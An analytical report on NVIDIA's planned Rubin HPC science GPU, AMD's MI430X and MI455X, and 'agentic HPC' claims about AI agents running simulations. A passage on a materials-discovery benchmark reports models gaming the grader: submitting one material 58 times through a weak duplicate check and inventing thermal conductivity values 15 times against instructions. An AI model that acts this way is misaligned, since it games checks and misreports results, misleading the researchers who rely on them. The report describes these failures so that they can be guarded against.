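AI and simulation benefit from different circuits, and a chip has room for only so many. NVIDIA used to serve both with one flagship GPU, but AI now brings in so much money that NVIDIA designs the chip largely around it. Scientists might therefore want a GPU of their own. Although that market is tiny next to AI, the most plausible reasons for NVIDIA to serve it are competition from AMD and the prospect of commercial buyers. Sharing parts with the AI chips would keep the cost down.

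### How much AI speed does FP64 cost?

An FP64 multiplier is about five times as large as a single-precision one and, by the same rule, about 700 times as large as one for the four-bit numbers used in AI, which have only two significant bits. The real gap is smaller because the adders, wiring and data paths around the multiplier don't shrink as much.

AMD's two newest GPUs give a more practical estimate of the tradeoff. The MI455X is for AI and the MI430X is mainly for science. Both have up to 256 work group processors, AMD's rough equivalent of SMs, and the same amount and speed of memory. AMD lists the MI455X at 40.3 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic and 5 teraflops in double precision (FP64). It projects 9.2 petaflops and 288 teraflops for the MI430X. AMD therefore gave up about 31 petaflops of four-bit speed to gain 283 teraflops of FP64, or about 110 four-bit operations for each double-precision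 one. This ratio is rough because the two GPUs' dies may differ in size and clock rate.

AMD had already been moving its chips towards AI. Its MI300X GPU had 38 active compute units on each compute die. The successor, the MI355X, has 32, but each unit does twice as many eight-bit operations per clock cycle, as Tom's Hardware reported from a chip design conference. Each die therefore does 68% more eight-bit operations per cycle with 16% fewer compute units.

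Circuits that move data can be specialised too. Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X* (2026) describes hardware that reads a block of a matrix from the cache once and copies it to several processors, delivering up to four times as much data per read. This works for matrix multiplication because many processors need the same block. In a calculation on an irregular mesh, the processors mostly need different numbers, so the hardware would help little. Rubin also has a dedicated stage for compressing a language model's word-comparison scores, according to ServeTheHome, but simulations don't use it.

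The conflict is only partial, since faster HBM helps both kinds of work.

### When one flagship served both

NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 was a leading chip in both AI and scientific computing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee put more than 27,000 of them in Summit, which became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2018. OpenAI used V100s to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The A100 and H100 also went to both supercomputing centres and AI companies, so NVIDIA could spread the cost of each design over both groups of customers.

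The table compares 16-bit Tensor Core speed, which mainly benefits AI, with native FP64 speed on the ordinary arithmetic units. The Rubin figures come from NVIDIA.

| GPU | 16-bit Tensor Core speed (teraflops) | Vector FP64 (teraflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 7.8 | 16 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 9.7 | 32 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 34 | 29 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 40 | 63 |
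| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 33 | 121 |

Between the V100 and the H100, FP64 speed more than quadrupled. Since then, Tensor Core speed has quadrupled again while FP64 speed has barely changed. The shift is larger than the table shows, because much of the computation in newer AI models uses eight-bit or four-bit numbers, which Rubin processes even faster.

The reason is the growth of NVIDIA's data-centre business. It brought in about $1.9 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2018. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it brought in $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier, NVIDIA reported. That was about 93% of the company's revenue that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

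### What happened to Rubin CPX?

NVIDIA has also planned specialised chips within AI, where a language model's work has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole input at once. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data, so calculation speed limits it. In the second, decode, the model generates its answer, and this phase is memory-bound.

Rubin CPX was a GPU for prefill on very long inputs, such as a large codebase. Because prefill needs less bandwidth, NVIDIA replaced the HBM with 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, a cheaper memory common in gaming GPUs. Huang introduced CPX in September 2025 as part of "a new category of processors", as quoted in ITPro's *Nvidia hails ‘another leap in the frontier of AI computing’*. NVIDIA planned to release it at the end of 2026.

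Six months later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) noted that CPX was missing from Huang's keynote and slides at GTC, the company's main conference. Buck then told reporters, "we've pulled CPX. It's still a good idea", according to the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026). He said NVIDIA wanted to concentrate on decode that year and could bring out only a limited number of chips.

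ServeTheHome noted that NVIDIA had never officially cancelled CPX. Wccftech reported in *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* that a similar chip might arrive with Feynman, a later GPU generation. CPX is therefore best described as shelved, with no release date.

### Why the Groq LPU took its place

NVIDIA prioritized the Groq 3 LPU, or language processing unit, which speeds up decode. PC Gamer thought CPX most likely disappeared because of NVIDIA's $20 billion deal to license technology from Groq, the AI chip company that developed the LPU.

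An LPU keeps a model's weights in memory on the chip, which Buck said has seven times the bandwidth of HBM. But each LPU holds only about 500 megabytes, so a rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one Rubin GPU. NVIDIA therefore divides the work within each step of decode. The LPUs store the weights and run the model's expert layers, while Rubin GPUs compare the words in the text and store the intermediate data for each conversation. Buck said two racks of LPUs and one of Rubins can do a job that would otherwise need dozens of LPU racks.

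NVIDIA had a stronger commercial reason to keep the LPU than to keep CPX. The LPU would let very large models generate about 1,000 tokens a second at a price customers might pay, which Buck presented as a new tier of service. CPX would have made prefill cheaper, but Buck said ordinary GPUs were good enough for prefill for now.

NVIDIA could drop Rubin HPC for a similar reason, since Rubin already runs simulations. If the new chip is only somewhat cheaper or faster, NVIDIA could decide that Rubin is good enough. Rubin HPC would be harder to drop if its sparse data acceleration made some programs several times as fast.

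### How did AMD divide its line?

Tom's Hardware reported that AMD first split its data-centre GPUs across different subsets of one architecture with the MI400 series. The earlier MI355X served both AI and science, and heise online called it a hybrid.

AMD builds these GPUs from many small dies, which makes variants easier to produce. The MI455X has eight compute dies, two dies for cache and memory connections, and two for links to other chips, according to xpu.pub (2026). heise online says the MI430X needs its own compute dies. Since both GPUs have the same memory capacity and bandwidth, AMD can probably reuse the other dies and would then need only one new die design, repeated eight times. AMD's ROCm software also supports both GPUs.

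AMD launched its AI chip, the MI455X, in July 2026 and aims to ship its science chip, the MI430X, in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*.

AMD markets the MI430X for both AI and traditional HPC, saying it lets organisations "consolidate these workloads on a single platform". The GPU's 9.2 petaflops of four-bit arithmetic is about a quarter of Rubin's dense speed, but enough to run many AI models alongside simulations. AMD has in effect made one GPU for AI and another for mixed work. NVIDIA hasn't said how much AI speed Rubin HPC will keep.

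### What would another chip cost?

NVIDIA has not published a development budget for Rubin HPC. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated the cost of designing a chip on a 5-nanometre process, a generation older than Rubin's, at about $540 million. In 2024 Huang said NVIDIA had spent roughly $10 billion developing Blackwell. A chip that reuses Rubin's SMs should cost far less to develop than an entire new generation.

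Suppose NVIDIA sells Rubin HPC for $40,000 at its current gross margin of 74.8%. Each sale leaves about $30,000 after production costs. NVIDIA would have to sell 18,000 GPUs to recover $540 million, or 334,000 to recover $10 billion.

The supercomputing market could reach the lower number. El Capitan alone has about 44,500 processors, although few machines are that large. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico plans three systems with a total of 4,034 Rubin GPUs (2,160, 1,298 and 576), according to TechDefused. According to NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt AI data centre holds 40,000 Rubins, about ten times as many.

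The HPC market is also small by NVIDIA's standards. In the early 2020s, analysts put worldwide sales of HPC servers at around $15 billion a year. NVIDIA's data-centre business now earns that much in under two weeks. More recent totals are less useful because they include many servers bought for AI.

The break-even numbers are too optimistic for two reasons. Some buyers of Rubin HPC would otherwise have bought Rubin, so their orders would add little profit. If half would have, NVIDIA would have to sell roughly twice as many to break even. Rubin HPC would also take up manufacturing capacity. If it has four dies the size of Rubin's, each Rubin HPC uses enough silicon for two Rubins, and NVIDIA would have to charge about twice Rubin's price to earn the same from that silicon. Packaging four large dies together would probably add to the cost.

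NVIDIA can easily afford the development. Its net income for the quarter was $65.3 billion, so $540 million is less than a day's profit. Factory space and engineers' time are probably harder to spare, as Buck's explanation for pulling CPX suggests.

### Why might NVIDIA build it anyway?

Sharing parts with other products lowers the cost of Rubin HPC, but isn't a reason to make it. NVIDIA may not need many new parts. Each Rubin package has 12 NVIDIA and HBM4 chips, according to NVIDIA's specifications. Eight are memory stacks and two are the main dies, so the other two are probably for connections to other chips. Rubin HPC could reuse the general layout, though its NVLink 7 connections would need new circuits, which NVIDIA may also need for other GPUs. The Vera CPU, the racks and the CUDA software already exist. NVIDIA makes few variants when one design is enough, and Buck said it would build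 only one version of Vera.

Competition from AMD better explains why NVIDIA would make a separate GPU for science. AMD's processors power the Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers, and its MI430X is due to go into three more: Discovery in the United States, Alice Recoque in France and Herder in Germany. These contracts are small for NVIDIA, but they influence which hardware scientists write software for. Laboratories also plan their machines years ahead, so announcing Rubin HPC in 2026 gives centres planning for 2028 a reason to consider it before they commit to AMD.

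ServerNews says investors will want to know whether the new chip can narrow AMD's lead in high-precision work. The routines NVIDIA highlighted need little FP64, so the company may be planning to compete on data movement instead.

Commercial analytics could bring in more customers than laboratories do. Most large companies run database queries, often on CPUs, to do things like total a retailer's sales by region. The database may sort the records by region and then add up each group, which is a reduction. NVIDIA lists both sorting and reductions under sparse data acceleration.

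GPU memory is a constraint because company databases can be much larger than the HBM. In the current NVL4, the link between the CPU and its GPUs should carry about 0.9 terabytes a second each way. Moving a full 1.5 terabytes from the CPU's memory to the GPUs would take 1.7 seconds, while a single Rubin could read that much from its own HBM in 0.08 seconds. A faster GPU would help most with data already in its memory or used many times.

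NVIDIA justifies a separate GPU for science by predicting that AI agents will enlarge the market for simulation. If that happens, the market's current size is a poor guide to sales in 2028, but NVIDIA has to commit to the design before it can know whether the prediction is right.

### Is this a return to traditional HPC?

ServerNews describes the announcement as formally a return to traditional HPC. It argues that NVIDIA had focused on AI in recent years and made little progress in FP64, relying on emulation instead.

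That describes the chips fairly, but NVIDIA never stopped selling to supercomputing centres, as the Los Alamos orders show. "Traditional" is also only partly accurate. NVIDIA is again treating simulation as a main design goal, but so far it has not promised more native FP64, which traditional HPC buyers usually ask about first.

In June, NVIDIA took the position that simulation, AI and data processing belong on one platform, and it was offering laboratories one GPU for all three. Rubin HPC is technically consistent with that position, because it will join Vera Rubin and run CUDA software, but the platform will now have separate GPUs for AI and science.

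### What could go wrong with two product lines?

Programs written in CUDA should run on both chips, but they need tuning to run well on each. A program tuned for one GPU divides its data to suit that chip's caches and number of cores, and the best choices may differ on another. Buck said NVIDIA's engineers made DeepSeek and similar AI models four times as fast on existing GPUs in four months, using 1.2 million GPU-hours. That is equivalent to about 400 GPUs running day and night. He said 400 engineers do such work. A university group that maintains a climate or chemistry program has far fewer resources, so it may tune for one chip and neglect the other. NVIDIA's ready-made libraries would reduce the problem for programs that use them.

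Computing centres also lose flexibility. A centre might buy 500 Rubins and 500 Rubin HPCs. In a week when its users need 700 GPUs for AI and 300 for simulation, 200 of the Rubin HPCs sit idle or run AI jobs they are less suited to. If such mismatches waste 20% of the machine's capacity, its GPUs must be 25% faster on average to match a centre with one type of GPU and no idle time. Large centres with steady demand could manage this better than small ones, and many already run separate groups of CPU and GPU nodes.

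Low-volume chips are also easier to cancel. NVIDIA shelved CPX even though it was meant for AI, the company's most profitable market. A signed contract with a laboratory might give Rubin HPC some protection, but it wouldn't guarantee the chip's release. In 2018, Argonne National Laboratory was due to receive Aurora, a supercomputer built around Intel's Knights Hill, a processor designed for HPC. Intel cancelled the chip in 2017, and the installation of a redesigned Aurora, which uses Intel GPUs instead, wasn't completed until 2023.

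## What does NVIDIA mean by "agentic HPC"?

In agentic HPC, an AI agent decides what to simulate, starts the calculation, reads the result and chooses the next one. NVIDIA used this idea in June 2026 to promote a single platform for AI and simulation, and again in November to promote Rubin HPC, a separate GPU for the simulations. NVIDIA now sells or plans hardware and software for every computing step, but there is much less evidence that agents can use these products well. In one test, AI models found more than 500 new materials by computer but proposed a plausible way to make only one.

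The phrase "agentic HPC" comes from the headline of Kampman's report on the chip. NVIDIA itself used the phrase "agentic science" in a release it published the same day.

### How did the pitch develop?

In its June release about supercomputers, NVIDIA described the Vera Rubin platform as "designed for the era of agents". The company promised native FP64 for simulations and fast AI arithmetic for surrogate models, which are AI models trained to approximate a simulation with much less computation. At a briefing that month, NVIDIA's Dion Harris described agents that call both simulators and surrogate models.

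NVIDIA was also releasing tools for agents to call. NVIDIA's *From Materials Simulation to Experimental Astronomy* introduced software that the company said would do in real time what takes CPUs hours or days. For biologists, the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit let agents predict protein structures or test how a drug molecule fits a protein. "Frontier models are the brains. BioNeMo is the scientific toolbox," Huang said in a statement quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces BioNeMo Agent Toolkit for agentic life sciences*.

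A similar toolkit for engineers followed in July. According to IT-Online, it gave agents access to simulation software and to PhysicsNeMo, NVIDIA's software for training AI models of physical systems. Timothy Costa, who runs NVIDIA's computational engineering business, said agents could run complex simulations and generate "high-fidelity data". Such data can train surrogate models, so the agents' simulations could also make later screening more accurate.

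In November, NVIDIA said that agents can use its CUDA-X libraries when they run complex simulations on Rubin HPC, according to the Polish news item *Nvidia zapowiada Rubina dla naukowców* (Wedelek, 2026).

The two versions of the pitch lead to different purchases. If agents constantly alternate between AI and simulation, a laboratory might prefer one GPU that does both, as NVIDIA suggested in June. A separate GPU makes sense only if the agents produce enough simulation work to keep it busy.

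Researchers also use "agentic" for AI that writes scientific software. NVIDIA (2026) listed a conference talk by one of its engineers on using agents to develop HPC programs, and another by a Los Alamos scientist on agentic workflows for cancer drug discovery. Coding agents could help laboratories adapt old programs to new GPUs, but NVIDIA's argument for Rubin HPC is mainly about agents that run simulations.

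### How would an agent search for a new material?

If a chipmaker stacks memory on top of a processor, data travels a shorter distance, but the insulating layers between the circuits trap heat. The chipmaker therefore needs an electrical insulator that conducts heat well.

*Material Discovery Bench*, a test of AI models by the materials company Discovered Materials, used this problem. A successful candidate needed a thermal conductivity above 20 watts per metre-kelvin, while silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator in chips, has about 1.4. The candidate also needed a dielectric constant (a measure of how strongly a material responds to an electric field) below 10, enough stiffness, and a crystal structure that stays stable when its atoms vibrate.

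With made-up but plausible numbers, one round of the search could go like this:

1. **The agent proposes candidates.** The language model suggests families of crystals and writes a short program that swaps elements in known structures. The program produces 10,000 candidates.
2. **A surrogate model screens them.** This neural network has learned from earlier quantum calculations to estimate the forces between atoms. At one second per candidate, it finishes in just under three hours on one GPU and rejects 99% of them.
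3. **Simulations test the remaining 100.** The usual method is density functional theory (DFT), which calculates how the electrons in a material arrange themselves. The program shifts atoms slightly and calculates the forces that pull them back. From these it works out how the crystal vibrates, whether it is stable and how well it conducts heat. At 20 GPU-hours each, the tests take 2,000 GPU-hours. Testing all 10,000 candidates this way would take 200,000.
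4. **The agent reads the results and chooses again.** It might notice that the best candidates contain light, strongly bonded atoms and propose more of that kind. The simulation results can also go into the surrogate model's training data.
5. **A laboratory checks the best few.** After several rounds, chemists or robots try to make the materials and measure their properties.

NVIDIA has not published an assignment of these steps to its chips, but their strengths suggest the following.

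| Step | Main computing work | Likely processor |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Generating text; building crystal structures | Rubin for the language model, Vera CPU for the program |
| Screen | Running a neural network | Rubin |
| Simulate | Solving physical equations | Rubin HPC from 2028; Rubin or CPUs until then |
| Read and choose | Extracting results; interpreting them | Vera CPU, then Rubin |
| Check | Making and measuring the material | None of these; the work is physical |

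The simulation step is less certain than the table suggests, because DFT may not suit Rubin HPC especially well. Many DFT programs spend much of their time on matrix multiplications and Fourier transforms. NVIDIA demonstrated emulated FP64 on Tensor Cores with two materials programs, BerkeleyGW and Quantum Espresso, so an AI GPU may already run this kind of work well. An agent designing a cooling plate would instead simulate fluid flow, perhaps on an irregular mesh. That involves the sparse matrices and scattered data that NVIDIA designed Rubin HPC for.

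The surrogate model can also pass a bad candidate, which wastes 20 GPU-hours, or reject a good one, which goes unnoticed because the laboratory never simulates it. Surrogates are usually least reliable on materials unlike those in their training data, which are often the most interesting ones. A laboratory could estimate how many good candidates it is missing by simulating a random sample of the rejects.

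In a guide to training models for science, NVIDIA (2026) warns that "without verification, errors compound across the workflow". If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error and an 8% chance of completing 50. A simulation can catch a bad proposal but not a mistake in its own input file, such as a wrong unit.

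### What is Nemotron for Science?

Nemotron for Science supplies the language model for the first and fourth steps. NVIDIA built the package around Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model it released in October that can read images as well as text. The model's weights are public, so a laboratory can run it on its own machines and keep unpublished data in-house. Deutscher reported that the model has 124 billion parameters and uses about a tenth of them at a time. This reduces the computation needed for each call, which matters because an agent may call the model thousands of times in one search.

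NVIDIA compared four models on 11 science benchmarks, and Nemotron came first on seven. It scored 75.9 on ChemBench and 39 on ether0, both chemistry tests. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so a model could do well on them without being able to set up a simulation or recognise a failed one.

The package also includes LitmusBench, a set of nearly 50,000 chemistry questions. NVIDIA says they draw on data from drug discovery experiments and cover properties such as how well a molecule dissolves and how the body processes it. Laboratories can use the questions to train a model and to test it, but they would have to keep the test questions out of the training data, or the model could score well by remembering answers.

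The third part is a set of training recipes. NVIDIA's example teaches the model to predict what an enzyme in the body will turn a drug into, using data from MetxBioDB, a database of experimentally confirmed reactions. The recipe uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the program scores each predicted molecule by how similar it is to the real one.

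Training on worked examples raised accuracy by 12%, and reinforcement learning then raised it by another 17%. If both are relative gains, the total improvement is 31%, but without the starting accuracy, these figures don't show how often the final model is right. Both gains are for prediction from experimental records, which involves no simulation.

A laboratory can train Nemotron on a stronger model's written reasoning before reinforcement learning. NVIDIA suggests using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the stronger model.

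### What did Lila Sciences' 61% measure?

Lila Sciences, a company that uses AI to plan and run experiments, trained its own version of Nemotron to design recipes for quantum dots, which are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres wide. Their colour depends partly on their size, so small changes in ingredients, temperature or time can give a different product. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) reported that Lila's model reached 61% accuracy, outperforming OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at much lower cost.

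The article gives no score for GPT-6 Astra, so the lead could be one percentage point or thirty. It also doesn't explain how Lila judged the recipes' accuracy. Lila could have compared the recipes with published ones, or made the quantum dots and measured them, which would be much stronger evidence.

The comparison was also between a specialized model and a general one, since Lila had trained Nemotron further and the article mentions no such training for GPT-6 Astra. The result is still useful to a laboratory choosing a model for one repeated task. It doesn't show that Nemotron is better at running a whole research project, and it is unrelated to simulation speed.

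24/7 Wall St. called the free dataset "effectively a loss leader" for NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA profits when agents use more computing time, whether they run its own model or someone else's.

### What do the new CUDA-X libraries do?

An agent can call CUDA-X libraries instead of writing its own routines. The additions at SC26 were mostly for astronomy and biology. cuSpa speeds up calculations on the outlines of cells, which biologists use to study how cells are arranged and interact. NVIDIA also packaged rapids-singlecell, an existing tool for analysing individual cells, to make it easier to install. Deutscher described another addition, cuPhoton.xLens, as a library for simulating the plasma in fusion reactors.

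cuPhoton.xBeam processes recordings from the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that observes black holes. Deutscher reported NVIDIA's claim that xBeam can do in eight minutes work that used to take a month.

The recordings need a lot of processing because the same radio wave reaches each telescope at a slightly different time. xBeam corrects for these delays, splits each signal into frequencies with a Fourier transform, and multiplies the signals from every pair of telescopes. Thirteen telescopes make 78 pairs. Other software then turns the results into an image.

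In a tutorial on xBeam, NVIDIA (2026) reported that xBeam processed 10 terabytes in 70 seconds on 64 Rubin GPUs. The same work took 8.89 hours on an x86 CPU, the standard type that Intel and AMD make. The whole system was therefore about 460 times faster, or about seven times faster per GPU.

The speedup in this test is too small to account for the claim about a month. Cutting 30 days to eight minutes is a speedup of 5,400 times, almost 12 times the speedup in the test. At the speed they reached in the test, the 64 GPUs could process about 69 terabytes in eight minutes, and the CPU would need about two and a half days for the same amount. The month must therefore refer to a slower computer, a different set of tasks or an older way of working.

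The test does show that 64 Rubins can roughly keep up with the telescopes. Each telescope records up to 64 gigabits a second, so all 13 together would produce 10 terabytes in about 96 seconds, and xBeam processed that much in 70.

xBeam analyses observations and does not simulate anything. NVIDIA says an agent can read the description of a recording, write the job file, start xBeam on a cluster and monitor the run. This would save astronomers some routine work. It is also easier than the materials search, because the agent follows a known procedure and doesn't have to decide what to investigate next.

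### Why does NVIDIA want a rack of CPUs?

Agents need CPUs to run the programs they write, prepare input files and extract results. Many simulations still run on CPUs because nobody has adapted them to GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) announced a rack of 192 Vera CPUs mainly for these simulations, which it calls "unaccelerated". Its examples are climate modelling and molecular dynamics.

Each Vera CPU has 88 cores, so a full rack has 16,896. NVIDIA lists about 300 terabytes of memory for the rack, and each CPU can read its share at up to 1.2 terabytes a second. The rack's total bandwidth is therefore up to 230 terabytes a second, the same as 12 Rubin GPUs at their current 19.2 terabytes a second each. Those 12 GPUs would have only about 3.5 terabytes of HBM, so the CPU rack is better suited to problems that need a great deal of memory. Programs that fit on GPUs and use them well would usually run faster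 there, because a rack of 72 Rubins has about 1,380 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, six times as much as the CPU rack.

In NVIDIA's tests, Vera delivered 1.9 times the performance of x86 CPUs. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the program was OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and that Vera delivered 2.4 times the performance per watt. If both figures come from the same test, Vera also used about 20% less power. Fluid simulations are often limited by memory bandwidth, one of Vera's strengths, so programs limited by arithmetic may gain less.

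DKRZ, Germany's climate computing centre, has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer. Rubin HPC is meant to speed up the stencils in climate models. A centre with a large model written for CPUs would first have to adapt it to GPUs, which can take years, but an agent can call the CPU version straight away.

### Can AI models run the loop?

*Material Discovery Bench* tested seven models on finding a heat-conducting insulator. Each run used 30 million to 100 million tokens. Discovered Materials accepted a candidate only if calculations showed that it was new, stable and within the limits for heat, electrical response and stiffness. It also asked the models for a recipe to make each material as a thin film.

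All seven models found materials that passed, averaging 1.3 to 4.0 per run. The recipes were much worse. The company used a language model to grade them against criteria written by specialists in making thin films, who also reviewed the grading. The table shows results for the four models with published recipe grades.

| Model | New materials per run | Recipes with critical flaws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% |
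| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% |

GPT-5.6 Sol produced the only recipe that reviewers considered plausible. The most common problem was a recipe with no reasonable way to get the atoms into the intended crystal structure. Some recipes would have been dangerous to try.

The two results may differ partly because of the feedback available. A model could calculate a candidate's properties and change the candidate if it failed. It had no comparable way to test a recipe, since each laboratory attempt takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. Faster simulation would let a model test more crystals, but would not by itself show how to make them.

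Some models also exploited weaknesses in the test. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times. A crystal is a small block of atoms that repeats in every direction, and a larger block containing several copies describes the same crystal. The company's software checked for duplicates by comparing only the blocks, so it counted the larger versions as new. Claude Opus 5 also did this, submitting one material ten times in a single run.

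In another run, Claude Fable 5 submitted invented thermal conductivity values 15 times in a row, despite instructions to submit only measured values and a warning that the grader would recalculate them. OpenAI's models made fewer attempts to cheat but became confused during long runs.

A laboratory could limit this kind of damage by having separate software take results directly from the simulation, so that the agent can't report numbers of its own. Catching duplicates would require comparing the crystals themselves. These checks would require more computing, but an agent that submits one material 58 times can also waste a lot of simulation time.

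The benchmark is limited evidence about agents in general because it covers one materials problem and a materials discovery company designed it. It also predates some of the models in NVIDIA's November announcements, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which may do better. Discovered Materials is trying, in its own laboratory, to make the one material that had a plausible recipe.

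## Do AI agents make faster simulation more valuable?

Agents probably make faster simulation more valuable when the whole search runs on computers, as in much engineering design. The gain is much smaller when every promising result has to wait for a laboratory test. Agents may also give part of the work to surrogate models, which run on ordinary AI GPUs and don't need a chip like Rubin HPC.

NVIDIA's argument combines Buck's statement that faster simulation means faster discovery with the reasoning that TechSpot reported. It has four steps:

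1. Agents will let research teams screen far more materials, molecules and designs than people could on their own.
2. Each candidate needs a simulation before anyone commits to an experiment or a prototype.
3. The speed of simulation limits the speed of discovery.
4. Demand for accelerated computing will therefore grow, and with it demand for Rubin HPC.

### Will agents propose more candidates than people can?

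AI agents almost certainly make faster simulation more valuable, but researchers were seldom short of candidates to simulate. A materials scientist can already generate thousands with a short script. Much of the labour comes afterwards, in preparing input files, restarting failed runs and reading the output. Fatma Kocer-Poyraz, a vice president at the engineering software company Altair, said that building simulation models "sometimes takes so much work" (AMD, 2024).

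Agents could increase demand most by taking over the work of setting up simulations. If an engineer needs four hours to set one up, they can set up ten in a 40-hour week. An agent that needs ten minutes and works day and night could set up about 1,000 a week.

A good agent would also skip some simulations. AISSAI's *AI in HPC*, a summary of panel discussions on AI in supercomputing, describes agents that decide "which computations to run at all" and notes that few researchers are working on them. An agent that learns from each result might find a good alloy after 50 simulations where a blind search needs 500. Total demand would then fall unless laboratories ran ten times as many searches. They might do so, since more projects are worthwhile when each search needs fewer simulations, but the net effect is unknown.

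### Does every candidate need a simulation?

AI agents don't make faster simulation more valuable if a surrogate model can give a good enough answer. In 2021, Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory said early surrogates were tens of thousands of times faster than simulations and could "potentially replace simulations" (Black, 2021). Weather forecasting is a good place to test whether surrogates are good enough, because forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened.

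Traditional weather models solve the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI weather models learn how the atmosphere develops from records of decades of past weather, and they can produce a forecast in minutes on one GPU. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each system produced an ensemble of 50 or more forecasts, which shows the range of likely outcomes.

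The test covered forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the better of the two AI models, the share was 9% to 17%. A simple statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's share to 9% to 16%, although the AI models still did better on scores that also count false alarms. The gap was smaller with readings from weather stations, where the AI models missed 50% to 52% of records and the uncorrected physics ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

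Six months earlier, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the type of forecast. Earlier studies mostly tested AI models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes them towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 36 and 42 degrees are equally likely, such a model forecasts 39 and misses the record when the temperature reaches 42.

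Whether AI or physics models appear better at forecasting extremes also depends on the scoring method. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three single-forecast AI models with the European centre's main physics model. The physics model tended to do better when they scored only the occasions when a record occurred. But that method ignores false alarms, so it rewards a model for predicting records too often. When the score included false alarms, the AI models generally did better. They missed more records than the physics model but raised fewer false alarms.

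*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) compares WeatherNext 2, under its research name, FGN, with the physics ensemble on tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 predicted storm locations better for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average error was under 10%. The AI forecast might therefore be more useful to an emergency planner deciding where to evacuate than to an engineer who needs the wind speed to calculate whether a roof will hold.

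Climate is harder for surrogates because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2080. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, gave AI models the observed sea temperatures from 1979 to 2024 and had them simulate the atmosphere. The models reproduced the past climate as well as a conventional physical model, but some underestimated the warming trend. The models' predictions also diverged from one another in tests outside the conditions they had learned from. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) calls good performance on the past "necessary but insufficient" for trusting a climate model.

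Surrogates have this problem in other fields too. Fanfarillo, in *AI Surrogates as Adjuncts to Traditional HPC Simulations*, warns that they often fail on rare events and outside the range of their training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) cites a study in which an AI model trained without the strongest cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms. But the limit is not fixed. The paper's own model, StormGen, generated rainstorms more extreme than any in its training data, from which the researchers had removed 96 extreme cases, including Hurricane Harvey. However, they directed StormGen to produce an extreme storm, which is easier than predicting that one is coming.

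In 2025 Bowen Deng and colleagues at Berkeley reported a similar weakness in three widely used materials surrogates, which underestimated the forces on atoms far from their resting positions because most of the training data showed atoms near those positions. Those forces affect how a crystal vibrates and conducts heat, so an agent searching for a heat-conducting insulator could reject good candidates. A few extra quantum calculations on displaced atoms corrected much of the error.

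### How much simulation do surrogates need?

Surrogates need simulations for training, and laboratories need more simulations to check the surrogates' results. Even AI weather models are trained on the output of a physical model, which combines past observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. Most also start each forecast from a picture made the same way, although the first models that work directly from observations are appearing. KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, lists adding simulated extremes to the training data as one way to improve forecasts of unprecedented weather.

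Training a surrogate can take an enormous amount of simulation. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, which contains more than 100 million quantum calculations that took about six billion hours of processor-core time. A machine with 100,000 cores would need almost seven years to run them. The laboratory said surrogates trained on such data can be 10,000 times as fast as the original method.

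But a surrogate's training is mostly done once. Simulating a group of atoms for a million time steps requires a million force calculations, so 100 such runs need as many calculations as the whole collection contains. After that, each further use of the surrogate saves simulation time. Demand for training data will therefore grow much more slowly than the number of questions agents ask, unless laboratories keep moving into areas where existing surrogates fail.

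Checking agents' proposals creates steadier demand for simulation. In the materials search described earlier, simulation accounts for nearly all the computing, even though the surrogate rejects 99% of the candidates. If an agent proposed a million candidates instead of 10,000 and the surrogate passed the same share, the laboratory would have to run 10,000 simulations instead of 100.

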